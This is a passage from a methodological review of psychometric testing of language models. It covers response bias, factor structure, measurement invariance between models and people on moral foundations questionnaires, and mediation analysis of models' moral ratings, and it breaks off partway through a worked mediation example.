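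These percentages describe differences between models, not how much of any one answer is bias. Suppose the standard deviation across models were only 0.1 points for the true trait and 0.3 points for bias. Bias would then account for 90% of the variation, but a typical score would be wrong by only about 0.3 points. A large share for bias can therefore mean that models are very biased or that they barely differ in the trait. Both seem to be true here, since the models' estimated traits cluster near the midpoint while their biases spread widely in both directions.

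Larger models are only slightly less biased. Among the open models, the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait, and was never statistically significant. But with 46 models, a correlation of −0.25 has a 95% interval from about −0.50 to 0.04, so a moderate decline is possible. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. They matched the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and had about twice that person's bias on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues think comparing models with the average of all human respondents is fairer because it removes random error, and by that standard even the proprietary models are clearly more biased than people. But averaging people also cancels real biases that point in opposite directions.

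Models' answers were less internally consistent on instruments with a higher proportion of reverse-keyed items. On instruments with few or no such items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 across models and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, values many researchers would take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was near zero and alpha was sometimes negative, reaching −0.52 on one task. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items. Among people, this correlation was −0.41, and balanced instruments remained reliable.

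Meyer and colleagues repeated this analysis under ten conditions, which varied whether earlier items stayed in the prompt, how they extracted the answer and whether they flipped the scale. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. To check whether models simply misread negations, which are common in reverse-keyed items, they removed the reverse-keyed items that contained one. This changed the correlations between F and R by no more than 0.08.

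### Is it really a response bias?

In the equation, b includes anything that moves answers to both kinds of item in the same direction, which could include a reaction to content. A model that developers have trained to deny having feelings might disagree with "I worry about things" because it doesn't worry, and with "I keep my cool" because it has no temper to control. Each answer makes sense, but the equation would count the pair as a bias towards low numbers. Meyer and colleagues note that items such as "I like to go to parties" assume the respondent has a body or a will.

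This explanation can't account for all of the results, such as five models repeating one number 300 times. It also doesn't fit the gambling tasks, where a model chooses between options A and B. The riskier option is sometimes A and sometimes B, so a preference for one letter doesn't reflect a view about risk.

The bias also doesn't look like acquiescence, the human tendency to agree with statements. Some models lean towards high answers and others towards low ones, so Meyer and colleagues doubt that training models to please users is the cause. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on questions about legal texts, first with two neutral options, such as "Valid" or "Void", and then in yes-or-no form. On 3,394 questions in English, GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times. A consistent model would also have answered "yes" 2,129 times when asked whether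 it agreed with that option, and "no" 2,129 times when asked whether it disagreed. GPT-4o answered "yes" 1,417 times and "no" 1,476 times.

Braun concludes that models prefer the word "no". The counts fit better with a tendency to reject the statement, because all five models endorsed the first option less often under both non-neutral wordings than under the neutral one. Either tendency is the opposite of acquiescence. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish, so researchers can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount.

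Meyer and colleagues list further limits. They tested only post-trained models in their default state, without personas. Their equation leaves out other response habits, such as a preference for the middle or the ends of a scale. They did not preregister their hypotheses, and their sample of 56 respondents is small for a study of individual differences.

### Factor structure across runs

Peereboom and colleagues' study of 365 people and three OpenAI models was one of the first to compare factor structures directly. It used a 60-item questionnaire on six personality traits and a 42-item one on "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty.

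They first tried confirmatory factor analysis with the six expected personality factors. The fit was mediocre even for people, with a CFI of 0.75. For GPT-3.5, the program estimated correlations above 1 between factors, which is impossible. For GPT-4, it found no solution. The other GPT-4 version, which they had left out because some of its answers never varied, chose "not at all like me" for every item on sadistic cruelty in all 401 runs. On the dark-trait questionnaire, the answers of the other two models had too little in common for any factor analysis.

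Exploratory factor analysis of people's answers to the personality items recovered most of the expected item groups. In both GPT models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits. A response bias would produce such a factor because it shifts the scores of all reverse-keyed items in the same direction after recoding. Varying the temperature did not cause this result, since Peereboom and colleagues also found no sensible structure at any of ten fixed temperatures.

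Average scores would have hidden these problems. In GPT-4's runs, honesty and humility correlated at between −0.22 and −0.24 with the four dark traits. These correlations were in the expected direction and could have been mistaken for evidence of validity. In GPT-3.5's runs, the same correlations were 0.40 or 0.41. Runs with higher honesty scores also had higher scores on the dark traits, as would happen if some runs contained higher numbers throughout.

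The failed fits show that the questionnaires don't work on these samples the way they do on people. These failures are weaker evidence that the models have no traits, because a trait that stays constant across runs can't produce correlations.

### Factor structure across models

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, avoided that problem by giving 45 questionnaires, on subjects from anxiety to religion, to 50 different models. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and ran a principal component analysis on the scores. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models, and the second for 12.0%. If the scores had been unrelated, the first would have accounted for about 8% by chance.

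Questionnaires designed to measure different things were therefore largely measuring the same difference between models. Scores on 32 of the 45 questionnaires correlated with the first component, positively or negatively, at a strength above 0.50. The correlation was above 0.90 for questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty.

Plisiecki and colleagues think the component partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. When they told models to answer as a typical human, the variance between models' answers to a typical item fell by about 61%. Several of the items with the largest drops were about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. Three psychology students rated what agreement with each item would imply about a person. Models with high scores on the component tended to agree more with items about inner life (r = 0.23) and less with items that make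 a person look good (r = −0.39).

These correlations are modest. The students' ratings of six properties together explained 22.1% of the differences in how items related to the component. The properties didn't include keying, so the component may also contain some of the response bias that Meyer and colleagues found. The items most closely linked to the component are also mixed. They include overwhelming emotions and friendship at work at one end, and impulsiveness and loneliness at the other. Still, a model's answers to almost any questionnaire about feelings could plausibly reflect its willingness to describe itself as having an inner life, rather than the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure.

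The 45 questionnaires included the MFQ-30, which 34 of the models answered in full. Plisiecki and colleagues kept two factors instead of the five that moral foundations theory predicts, and the first accounted for 23.5% of the variance in the answers. They also included a questionnaire about "gavagai", a word with no meaning, and its first factor accounted for 27.9%. The gavagai questionnaire has only eight items, which makes a high percentage easier to reach, but the comparison shows that we can infer little about content from such a figure.

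With 34 respondents and 32 items, any factor solution for the MFQ-30 is unstable. Two factors could reflect the division researchers often find in people between the "individualizing" foundations (care and fairness) and the "binding" ones (loyalty, authority and purity). They could also reflect the questionnaire's two halves, since respondents rate relevance in one and agreement in the other. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 464,229 people and found that the MFQ fitted much better when they allowed for these two kinds of item.

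### Moral questionnaires have no reverse-keyed items

Neither of the standard moral foundations questionnaires lets researchers separate the trait from a bias toward agreeing, because neither reverses the scoring of any item. Graham and colleagues instruct respondents to add up their six answers for each foundation on the MFQ-30, and Atari and colleagues average six answers per foundation on the MFQ-2. Atari and colleagues did try to cover both virtues and vices, so one proportionality item is about rewarding merit and another is about punishing cheaters, but agreeing with either one raises the score.

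Meyer and colleagues tested no moral scale, so applying their results to these questionnaires is an inference. If models answer moral items as they answer items about personality and risk, a care score is the sum of a trait (θ) and a bias (b), and the questionnaire can't separate the two. GPT-4o-mini's average care score of 4.64 in Aksoy's Western languages could mean a trait of 4.64 and no bias, or a trait of 4.14 and a bias of 0.5. Alpha across a set of models would probably be high, perhaps higher than among people, but it wouldn't be evidence that the items measure care.

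The bias would change a model's overall score on a foundation, and therefore distort any ranking of models by how much they "care". Comparing two foundations within one model is safer, because both scores include the same b, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was most stable within a single questionnaire, which supports this. The cancellation is incomplete near the ends of the scale. A model can't answer above 5, so a bias of 0.5 can raise a care score of 4.8 by at most 0.2, but can raise a purity score of 2 by the full 0.5.

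At least seven of the 36 items in the MFQ-2 describe the respondent's own emotions, such as getting upset when others are much richer. A model could score low on these items because it denies having emotions, whatever its moral views. The MFQ-30 has almost no items of this kind, which may be an advantage when testing language models.

The MFQ-30 has two unscored items that serve as a crude check on whether a respondent is reading the questions. One asks whether it is relevant to right and wrong that someone "was good at math", which should get a low answer, and the other states that it is better to do good than bad, which should get a high one. Andersen and Dichas used these items to test six open models on the Norwegian version, with answers from 1 to 6. They calculated the probability that a model would answer both items on the correct side of the scale, and required it to be at least 92.2%,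 the proportion of people who did so. Three models passed, and the other three gave answers that hardly depended on the question.

A model that gives the same answer to every question can still score close to human averages. If it answered 4 to everything, it would score 24 on each foundation, which is less than one standard deviation from the Norwegian average on all five. Those averages range from 20.0 for purity to 27.0 for fairness.

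Andersen and Dichas then reversed the scale so that 1 meant the most agreement or relevance. Qwen3-8B's probability of passing fell from 99% to 30%, which suggests that it had been responding to the digits more than to their meaning. Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B still passed, but their profiles moved considerably closer to the human average. Gemma's squared distance from that average fell from 5.42 to 2.80, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 8.98 to 4.42. Jung and colleagues found the same weakness in their tests of morality, sexism and racism, where reversing the order of the options changed the answers far more than small changes in wording or punctuation did.

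Andersen and Dichas average the two versions for models that pass under both. This cancels a bias towards high digits, which raises the score in one version and lowers it in the other. It doesn't cancel a bias towards the word "agree", which raises the score in both. Reverse-keyed items reveal both kinds of bias, so a moral questionnaire for models could pair each care item with one such as "Other people's pain is none of my business". Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale for only half of the items, which takes less computation but which nobody had tested when they wrote.

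There is some evidence that moral scores contain more than bias. Jung and colleagues compared scores on different tests across their 17 models and found the relationships they expected from human research, including a weak negative correlation between the fairness foundation and hostile sexism. A general tendency to choose high numbers would make that correlation positive, so something else must also affect the scores. That could be concern for fairness, but post-training that teaches models to give socially acceptable answers could also raise the fairness score and lower the sexism score.

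### Vignettes that all describe violations

Vignettes can have the same problem. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave models from six companies 116 short descriptions of moral violations, such as a teenager laughing at an amputee on the subway. The models rated each violation from 0 to 4 for how wrong it was. Kirgis then used principal component analysis to validate moral foundations theory in models.

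Kirgis sees some of the results as support for the theory. Models that rated violations of loyalty more severely also tended to rate violations of authority and sanctity, the other two binding foundations, more severely. Care and fairness, which the theory also expects to correlate, were not strongly correlated. Care instead correlated strongly with sanctity and authority, and Kirgis suggests this may be because developers try to prevent toxic output of every kind. In the component analysis, models differed most in how they rated loyalty, and next in how they rated sanctity relative to fairness and liberty.

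A difference in severity would also explain many of the positive correlations. Every moral vignette describes something wrong, so a model that tends to give high numbers will rate violations of every foundation more severely than a model that tends to give low ones. The component analysis can't rule this out, because it used only 16 rows of responses to 100 vignettes and Kirgis doesn't report how much variance either component explains.

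Two other results are harder to attribute to severity. On average, models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less wrong. Adding the same amount to every rating can't produce differences in both directions. Kirgis also included harmless breaches of convention, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone. Most companies' models rated these close to 0, so those models weren't giving high numbers to everything. The models from Meta and xAI rated them at least as severely as people did, which could be a sign of a bias toward high ratings.

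The same bias affects studies of harm. Suppose a researcher asks many models how harmful the nurse's act was and how wrong it was, with high numbers meaning "very" on both scales. Each rating is the model's view plus its bias, b. Even if the models' views on harm and wrongness were unrelated, the two ratings would correlate across models, and the correlation would equal the share of the variance due to bias. With the shares that Meyer and colleagues found for neuroticism, the correlation would be 0.84 across models and 0.09 across people.

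Asking how acceptable the act was, instead of how wrong, would expose this bias. If the models' views of harm and wrongness are linked, their ratings of harm and acceptability should correlate negatively, whereas bias pushes the correlation up. Another solution is to study one model's ratings of many acts. A constant b then raises every rating equally and leaves the correlation between harm and wrongness unchanged, as long as the ratings don't reach the ends of the scale.

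## Can a model's moral scores be compared with human scores?

Researchers often compare a model's questionnaire scores with human averages, as Aksoy did with the MFQ-2 and Andersen and Dichas did with the Norwegian MFQ-30. If a model averages 4.6 on care and people average 4.0, we can conclude that the model puts more weight on care only if the questionnaire works the same way for both. Otherwise, the difference may come from the measurement, as when a Fahrenheit thermometer reads 68 and a Celsius one reads 20 in the same room.

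Psychologists call the condition measurement invariance. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defined it as

F(x | η, g) = F(x | η) for all x, η and g

Here η is the respondent's level of the construct, g is their group, and F is the probability that they give an answer of x or lower. As Wu, Li and Zumbo explain, once we know a respondent's true level, knowing their group should not change the probability of any score. A questionnaire can be invariant even if the groups differ in the construct itself. For example, if language models put more weight on care than people do, they should score higher on it.

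### Structure, loadings and intercepts

Researchers usually test the condition in steps, using the one-factor model with a separate intercept and loading for each group:

x = τ_g + λ_g η + ε

Each step requires more of the equation to be the same in both groups.

| Level | What has to be the same | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which construct | Speaking of the same set of constructs, without comparing numbers |
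| Metric | Also the loadings (λ) | Comparing how much a construct varies and what it relates to |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts (τ) | Comparing average levels of the construct |
| Residual | Also the error variances | Treating raw scores as fully interchangeable |

The scalar level is enough for comparing averages in this equation, because the errors average to zero. Meredith argues that a fair test for jobs or university places has to reach the residual level.

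Suppose a person and a model both have a level of 2 on some trait, and an item has a loading of 0.8 for both. If the item's intercept is 1 for people and 2 for models, the person's expected answer is 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 and the model's is 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. The model scores one point higher even though both have the same level of the trait. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows show other problems that can arise. Each pair of numbers lists the person first.

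| Trait | Intercept | Loading | Person's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 and 0.75 | 1 and 2 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the second row, the unequal intercepts hide a real difference. In the last two rows, the loadings differ, so the size of the false gap depends on how much of the trait the respondents have, and no single correction would remove it.

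The standard test is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. Researchers fit the same factor structure to the human and model data, first with separate loadings and intercepts, then with equal loadings, then with equal loadings and intercepts. Fit usually worsens at each step, and a common rule allows the comparative fit index (CFI) to fall by at most 0.010 and the RMSEA, a measure of misfit, to rise by at most 0.015. The RMSEA should also ideally stay below 0.06. For answers on a short scale such as 1 to 5, Lin recommends testing thresholds instead of intercepts. A threshold is the level of the construct at which a respondent moves from one option to the next, for example from 3 to 4.

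This test can miss a bias that affects every item equally. Suppose all six care items have a loading of 0.8 and models answer each one a point too high. The program can fit these answers exactly with equal intercepts by estimating the models' trait level 1.25 units too high (1/0.8). Scalar invariance then seems to hold, and the bias looks like concern for care. Reverse-keyed items would expose the mistake, but the standard moral foundations questionnaires have none. A bias that affects only some items is easier to find. For instance, if models deny having emotions and so score low only on the items about getting upset, equal intercepts will fit badly.

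### Personality tests on GPT and Llama

Most of the evidence on language models comes from personality questionnaires. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are all now old. They measured how often each model agreed with both of two opposite statements, such as being extraverted and introverted. Their index is 0 for a consistent respondent and 4 for one that strongly agrees with everything. The average was close to 0 among about a million people, 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models. GPT-4's score did not differ significantly from the human scores, since 11% of people scored at least as high.

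Sühr and colleagues then gave the models the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, while the models played 100 different characters. The table shows how well three factor structures fitted the answers, for characters who answered all the items in one conversation. They regard a comparative fit index (CFI) of at least 0.95 as acceptable.

| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait | CFI, all five traits together |
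|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |

Alpha was higher for GPT-4 and Llama 2 than for people, although the structures that would justify averaging the items fitted the models' answers badly. People's answers also missed the cut-off for acceptable fit in every column, and with one factor per trait they fitted hardly better than GPT-4's. The clearest difference is that dividing each trait into three facets (sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion) brought people's answers close to an acceptable fit but made the fit worse for both GPT models. Extra factors should rarely make the fit worse, so problems in estimating the structure may explain part of that drop. The human figure in the last column also comes from a different Big Five questionnaire.

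Sühr and colleagues conclude that the BFI-2 is not invariant between people and these models. Their evidence is that the configural step failed. No structure fitted the models' answers well enough for them to compare loadings or intercepts formally.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare how strongly the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" loads on open-mindedness in people and in GPT-4. The loading was 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. The square of the loading is the share of the variance in answers that open-mindedness explains, which is 36% for people and about 6% for GPT-4. They conclude that the item can't measure GPT-4's personality.

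The comparison is less direct than it looks, because these are standardised loadings, which depend on how much the respondents vary. Suppose the item works identically in both groups, with a raw loading of 0.6 and an error variance of 0.64. If the trait has a standard deviation of 1, the standardised loading is 0.60. If the standard deviation is 0.35, the standardised loading is

0.6 × 0.35 / √(0.6² × 0.35² + 0.64) = 0.25

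Runs of one model probably vary less than people do. GPT-4 gave the same answer in every run to 18 of the 60 items, so those items had to be left out. The drop from 0.60 to 0.25 could therefore occur even if metric invariance held.

In GPT-4's runs, the item also loaded at 0.24 on neuroticism and −0.21 on conscientiousness, almost as strongly as on open-mindedness, and low variation doesn't explain these loadings as easily. The factor called open-mindedness may also differ between the two groups, because each factor takes its name from the trait whose items load on it most strongly overall. This again points to a difference in structure, so it is too early to ask whether the loadings match.

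### Invariance among simulated people

Results are more favourable when researchers ask a model to imitate a population. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o-mini play about 300 British people of specified ages, genders and, in most studies, ethnicities. It compared the model's answers with those of real samples in four studies.

On a scale measuring awareness of climate change, even the configural step failed (CFI 0.894, RMSEA 0.099). Yet the typical scores of real and simulated respondents did not differ significantly on any of the four subscales, so a researcher who compared only those scores would have judged the simulation successful. On a scale measuring confidence with computers, the configural step succeeded (CFI 0.953). Requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI to 0.937, a drop slightly more than the rule's limit, and requiring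 equal intercepts lowered it to 0.906. The other two studies used new scales that Cipriani and colleagues had developed from simulated answers, and these scales reached scalar invariance.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested digital twins, a more detailed kind of simulation in which a model is prompted with a real person's earlier survey answers and asked to respond as that person would. They used four models and two Big Five questionnaires. They looked for groups of items whose answers were closely connected, rather than for factors, and tested whether the groups and loadings matched those in human data.

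On the first questionnaire, twins based on Gemma 4 31B reproduced the five expected groups of items however much information the prompt contained. Those based on gpt-oss-120b did so with four kinds of prompt, DeepSeek V4-Flash with three and Qwen 3.5 Plus with one. Most other comparisons matched after Zhang and Ma removed the items in the wrong group. Metric invariance failed in every comparison with people, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings. On the second questionnaire, fewer than half of the items had significantly different loadings, and every comparison reached partial metric invariance. But people's answers to that questionnaire didn't divide cleanly into the five traits.

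Zhang and Ma also tried to correct the twins' answers on the first questionnaire with data from some of the real people. Shifting the answers to each item by a fixed amount nearly eliminated the differences in average trait scores, but hardly improved the correlations between the twins' trait scores and people's. We should expect this, because a fixed shift corrects an item's intercept but doesn't change its loading.

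Loadings can also resemble each other by chance. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models as simulated survey respondents and measured how closely their loadings matched people's, on an index where 1 is a perfect match. On a work performance questionnaire, the average was 0.83, and every model with a usable factor solution did better than chance. On a measure of engagement, ten models did no better than chance, including one that scored 0.856. An average of 67% of subscale pairs in the simulated answers were too closely related to count as separate by a common criterion, compared with 33% in human data.

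In all these simulations, η describes the characters the model plays. Suppose a model plays 300 people and its answers to the care items have the same loadings and intercepts as real people's. This would show that the model has learned how such answers go together in a human population, which is useful for trying out a questionnaire cheaply. But it wouldn't show how much weight the model itself puts on care, just as a novelist's convincing characters don't reveal what the novelist values. A failed test wouldn't show that the model lacks a trait either, since it might only be bad at playing people. Sühr and colleagues' 100 characters raise the same problem, so their fit statistics are better evidence of how GPT-4 plays characters than of its own personality.

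To compare a model's own score with people's, a researcher needs evidence about how the items work when models answer without a character.

### People in different countries

Moral questionnaires often fail the same tests when only people answer them. Atari and colleagues recount that Iurino and Saucier (2020) gave a 20-item version of the MFQ-30 to people in 27 countries and found that it lacked the invariance needed for meaningful comparisons. In each of the first nine countries they analysed, the program estimated at least one correlation above 1 between two of the five foundations, which often means the structure has too many factors.

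Another study, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* (Doğruyol and colleagues, 2019), tested the short questionnaire in 30 societies. It found that the five factors were stable in both WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and others, but that the items' loadings differed. The two studies disagree about whether the configural step succeeds, but neither supports comparing average scores across countries, which requires equal loadings and intercepts. Atari and colleagues cite a further study which found that raw scores from Iran and the United States aren't directly comparable, because people in the two countries respond to the items differently.

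Atari and colleagues developed the MFQ-2 partly in response to such problems. To test whether it was comparable across 19 populations, they used alignment, a method that estimates each group's average and spread so that most loadings and intercepts are nearly equal across groups and only a few differ substantially. It doesn't require all of them to be equal. They concluded that the new questionnaire is reliable and valid across cultures. But they tested only people, so their results can't justify Aksoy's comparison between people and models.

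Results like these mean "human scores" are not a single standard. A questionnaire might work the same way for a language model and for Americans, but differently for Iranians.

Comparing a model with itself can raise the same difficulty. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gave the MFQ to models in six languages and found that a model's moral profile could differ between languages. This could be because the model expresses different values in each language or because the translated items have different intercepts. The study treats the profiles only as a supplementary check, not as direct evidence of a model's internal moral orientation. Intercepts may even change within one questionnaire. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites research by Salecha and colleagues in which models' answers moved towards the socially desirable end by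 up to 1.2 standard deviations as the models answered more items.

### Is invariance necessary?

Lin holds that researchers can't interpret comparisons between groups until they have demonstrated scalar or threshold invariance. Sühr and colleagues also call invariance a necessary condition in their position paper. They add that similar averages are weak evidence of a shared trait, because a model that gives the same answer to every item can also score close to people. If the scores differ, a researcher can always say that the model has a different personality, so neither result could count against the claim that it has one.

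One objection to this standard is that it would rule out much research on people. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) summarises a long dispute about this in cross-cultural psychology. Christian Welzel, among others, argues that strict invariance is too much to ask and that researchers have overstated the problem of non-invariance. According to an analysis by Sokolov, Welzel's own index of support for personal freedom and equality isn't invariant across countries. Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring violations of invariance leads to wrong conclusions.

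Whether a violation of invariance rules out a comparison depends on how large the violation is relative to the difference in scores. An intercept difference of 0.4 could entirely explain the gap of 0.37 points between GPT-4o-mini's care scores in Aksoy's Western and non-Western languages, but not a gap of two points. A researcher who can't establish invariance could at least report how large a violation would overturn the conclusion. There is less reason to assume that the violation is small for language models than for people, because Meyer and colleagues found that response bias explains most of the variation between models on personality scales but little of the variation between people.

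Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, reject such tests for a different reason. They study how well models simulate people, and call it "trivial and irrelevant" to judge this by factor loadings or invariance. They expect simulations to fail invariance tests because human populations often do when compared with one another, and repeated failures wouldn't show whether the simulations were improving. They prefer to check whether simulated personality traits change with age as people's do, and found that more detailed character descriptions brought the simulated age trends closer to the human ones.

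This is a reasonable way to measure progress, but average scores can follow the right curve even if the items don't measure the right traits. Bai and colleagues also insist that researchers should assess simulated people by the same methods as real ones, so it is odd to drop invariance tests, which psychologists routinely use with real people. These tests can also provide more detail than a pass or fail. Zhang and Ma's results distinguished between models and between prompts, and identified the problematic items.

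Didenko and colleagues compared models only with each other, not with humans. They gave 20 models 224 scenarios, each offering a choice between two defensible actions that reflect opposite values, and tested whether the models kept the same rank order when the topic, the model's role, the language or the temperature changed. The order was fairly stable, even though the scores moved by more than 20% of the scale.

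A stable rank order supports the claim that one model chooses, for example, the secular option more often than another, but it doesn't establish why. Didenko and colleagues presented the options in a fixed order. In 129 of the 141 scenarios where a word-based check could identify the option that raised the score, that option came second. A model that preferred whichever option came second would therefore rank high under every condition. The researchers found no substantial order effects in a pilot study, but kept no record of its size or which models it included.

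Claims about the answers alone don't require measurement invariance. Without it, a researcher can still report that a model gives higher ratings than Norwegians do on six care items, or use a model in place of human respondents to predict their average answers. Invariance is needed to interpret the difference in ratings as a difference in moral concern.

### A sample of models

A proper test of the MFQ-2 would compare a group of models with a group of people. Two hundred runs of one model can't stand in for a group of models, because they all share the same level of the trait. Cipriani and colleagues cite guidelines that recommend ten respondents per item or at least 300 in total. Ten per item would mean 360 models for the questionnaire's 36 items. Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models, and Plisiecki and colleagues tested 50.

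Sühr and colleagues' position paper mentions a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, but many of these derive from a few pre-trained networks. Suppose the 4,500 came from 50 original networks, with 90 versions of each, and answers from versions of the same network correlated at 0.5. The models would then provide about as much information on the average score as 99 independent models, according to the design-effect formula.

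It is also unclear which models belong in the population. A list of downloadable models includes many specialised for writing code and leaves out the proprietary systems that most people use. The position paper warns that a test might not be invariant between language models, since developers train them on different data and for different purposes. The models would then not share a single set of loadings and intercepts. A researcher could choose a narrower population, such as general-purpose chatbots released in one year, but it might contain too few independent models for factor analysis.

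Even with enough models, the test requires a factor structure that fits each group separately. If the five-factor structure is wrong for both people and models, its loadings don't describe how either group answers, and equal loadings wouldn't be evidence about care or purity. Requiring equal loadings can't fix a structure that fits badly. Researchers would first have to find one that fits, perhaps by testing the care items alone.

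Some comparisons between people and models require less. Suppose respondents rate how harmful the nurse's act is when the patient sleeps on and when the patient wakes up and weeps, and let η be how much harm they perceive in each version. Subtracting one rating from the other removes the intercept:

(τ + λη₂) − (τ + λη₁) = λ(η₂ − η₁)

If the tears raise people's ratings by 1.5 points and a model's by 2.1, different loadings could explain the gap. With a loading of 0.5 for people and 0.7 for the model, the same three-unit rise in perceived harm would produce both increases. Different intercepts can't explain the gap, provided the ratings stay away from the ends of the scale. A researcher therefore needs metric invariance, but not scalar invariance, to conclude that the model is more sensitive to the patient's suffering. Testing whether the tears raise the model's ratings requires neither,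 because it doesn't compare the model with people.

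## Can mediation analysis show that a model condemns acts because they seem harmful?

Suppose a model rates the nurse's act as more wrong when the patient wakes up and weeps. The tears may have made the act seem more harmful, and therefore more wrong. Or they may have affected the verdict in some other way, for instance by making the whole story sound nastier. Psychologists often use mediation analysis to choose between these explanations. It estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third, called the mediator. Schein and colleagues used it to argue that disgusting acts seem wrong mainly because they seem harmful.

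Mediation analysis needs only three columns of numbers, so anyone can run it on a model's ratings. But interpreting the result requires assumptions that can't be confirmed from those numbers, and some are especially doubtful for language models.

### Two regressions

Let X be 1 if the patient weeps and 0 if the patient sleeps on. M is the harm rating and Y is the wrongness rating. The researcher fits two equations:

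M = i₁ + aX + e₁

Y = i₂ + c′X + bM + e₂

Here i₁ and i₂ are intercepts, and e₁ and e₂ are errors. The slope a is how much the tears raise the harm rating. The slope b is how much the wrongness rating rises with each extra point of harm, among ratings of the same version of the story. The direct effect, c′, is the difference the tears make to wrongness when the harm rating stays the same. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

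Y = (i₂ + bi₁) + (c′ + ab)X + (e₂ + be₁)

The total effect of the tears is therefore c′ + ab, where ab is the indirect effect. If the tears raise harm by 2 points, each point of harm goes with 0.4 more points of wrongness, and the direct effect is 0.3, then the indirect effect is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, or 73% of the total effect of 1.1.

Because ab is a product of two estimates, its sampling error is often lopsided, so the usual confidence interval formula suits it poorly. Researchers instead use a bootstrap, in which they draw a new sample of the same size from their data, with replacement, refit both equations and record ab, then repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded values is the interval, and if it excludes zero, they usually report mediation. With a language model, they should resample whole vignettes, because separate runs of a vignette aren't independent respondents.

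### The assumptions

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, define the indirect effect without using regressions. Let M(1) and M(0) be the harm that a respondent would perceive with and without the tears. Let Y(t, m) be the wrongness rating they would give after reading version t if they perceived an amount of harm m. When the story includes the tears, the indirect effect is

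δ(1) = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

The last term is the rating a respondent would give after reading about the tears but perceiving only as much harm as if the patient had stayed asleep. Nobody can observe this rating. Suppose a respondent would rate the act 4 without the tears, 6 with them, and 4.5 in the unobservable case. The indirect effect is then 1.5 (6 − 4.5) and the direct effect is 0.5 (4.5 − 4).

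Imai and colleagues estimate this quantity under two assumptions, which they together call sequential ignorability. The first is that nothing affects both the version a respondent reads and the ratings they give. A researcher can ensure this by assigning versions at random. The second is that the mediator and the outcome have no unmeasured common cause. Random assignment can't ensure this, because the researcher randomises the tears, not the harm that respondents perceive, and a randomised experiment can't directly test it either.

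Imai and colleagues use the example of an experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The public-order report raised the importance that students gave to public order by 0.67 points. It also lowered their tolerance of the Klan by 0.54 points, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. These results don't establish that concern for order reduced tolerance, because the students' politics could affect both. Imai and colleagues note that conservatives tend to worry more about public order and are sometimes more sympathetic to groups like the Klan. That would make a real indirect effect look smaller than it is, so an unmeasured common cause can hide mediation as well as create a false appearance of it.

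Researchers can add measured common causes to the regressions, but this is only straightforward when the treatment doesn't affect those causes. If the tears make respondents angry, and anger raises both ratings, controlling for anger isn't enough without further assumptions.

### How to get 91% from nothing

Moral ratings are likely to have a common cause. Suppose a model forms a single impression of how bad an act is, G, and that both of its ratings are that impression plus random noise:

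G = X + g

M = G + u

Y = G + v

The tears raise G by one point. The term g is how bad the rest of the vignette is, and u and v are the noise in the two ratings. The harm rating has no effect on the wrongness rating in these equations, so the true indirect effect is zero.

Suppose g, u and v are unrelated, each with a variance of 1. The tears raise both ratings by one point, so a = 1 and the total effect is also 1. Among vignettes in the same version, the two ratings have only g in common, so their covariance is 1. The variance of the harm rating is 1 + 1 = 2. The slope b is the covariance divided by this variance, or 0.5. The indirect effect, ab, is therefore 0.5, so half the effect of the tears appears to pass through perceived harm.

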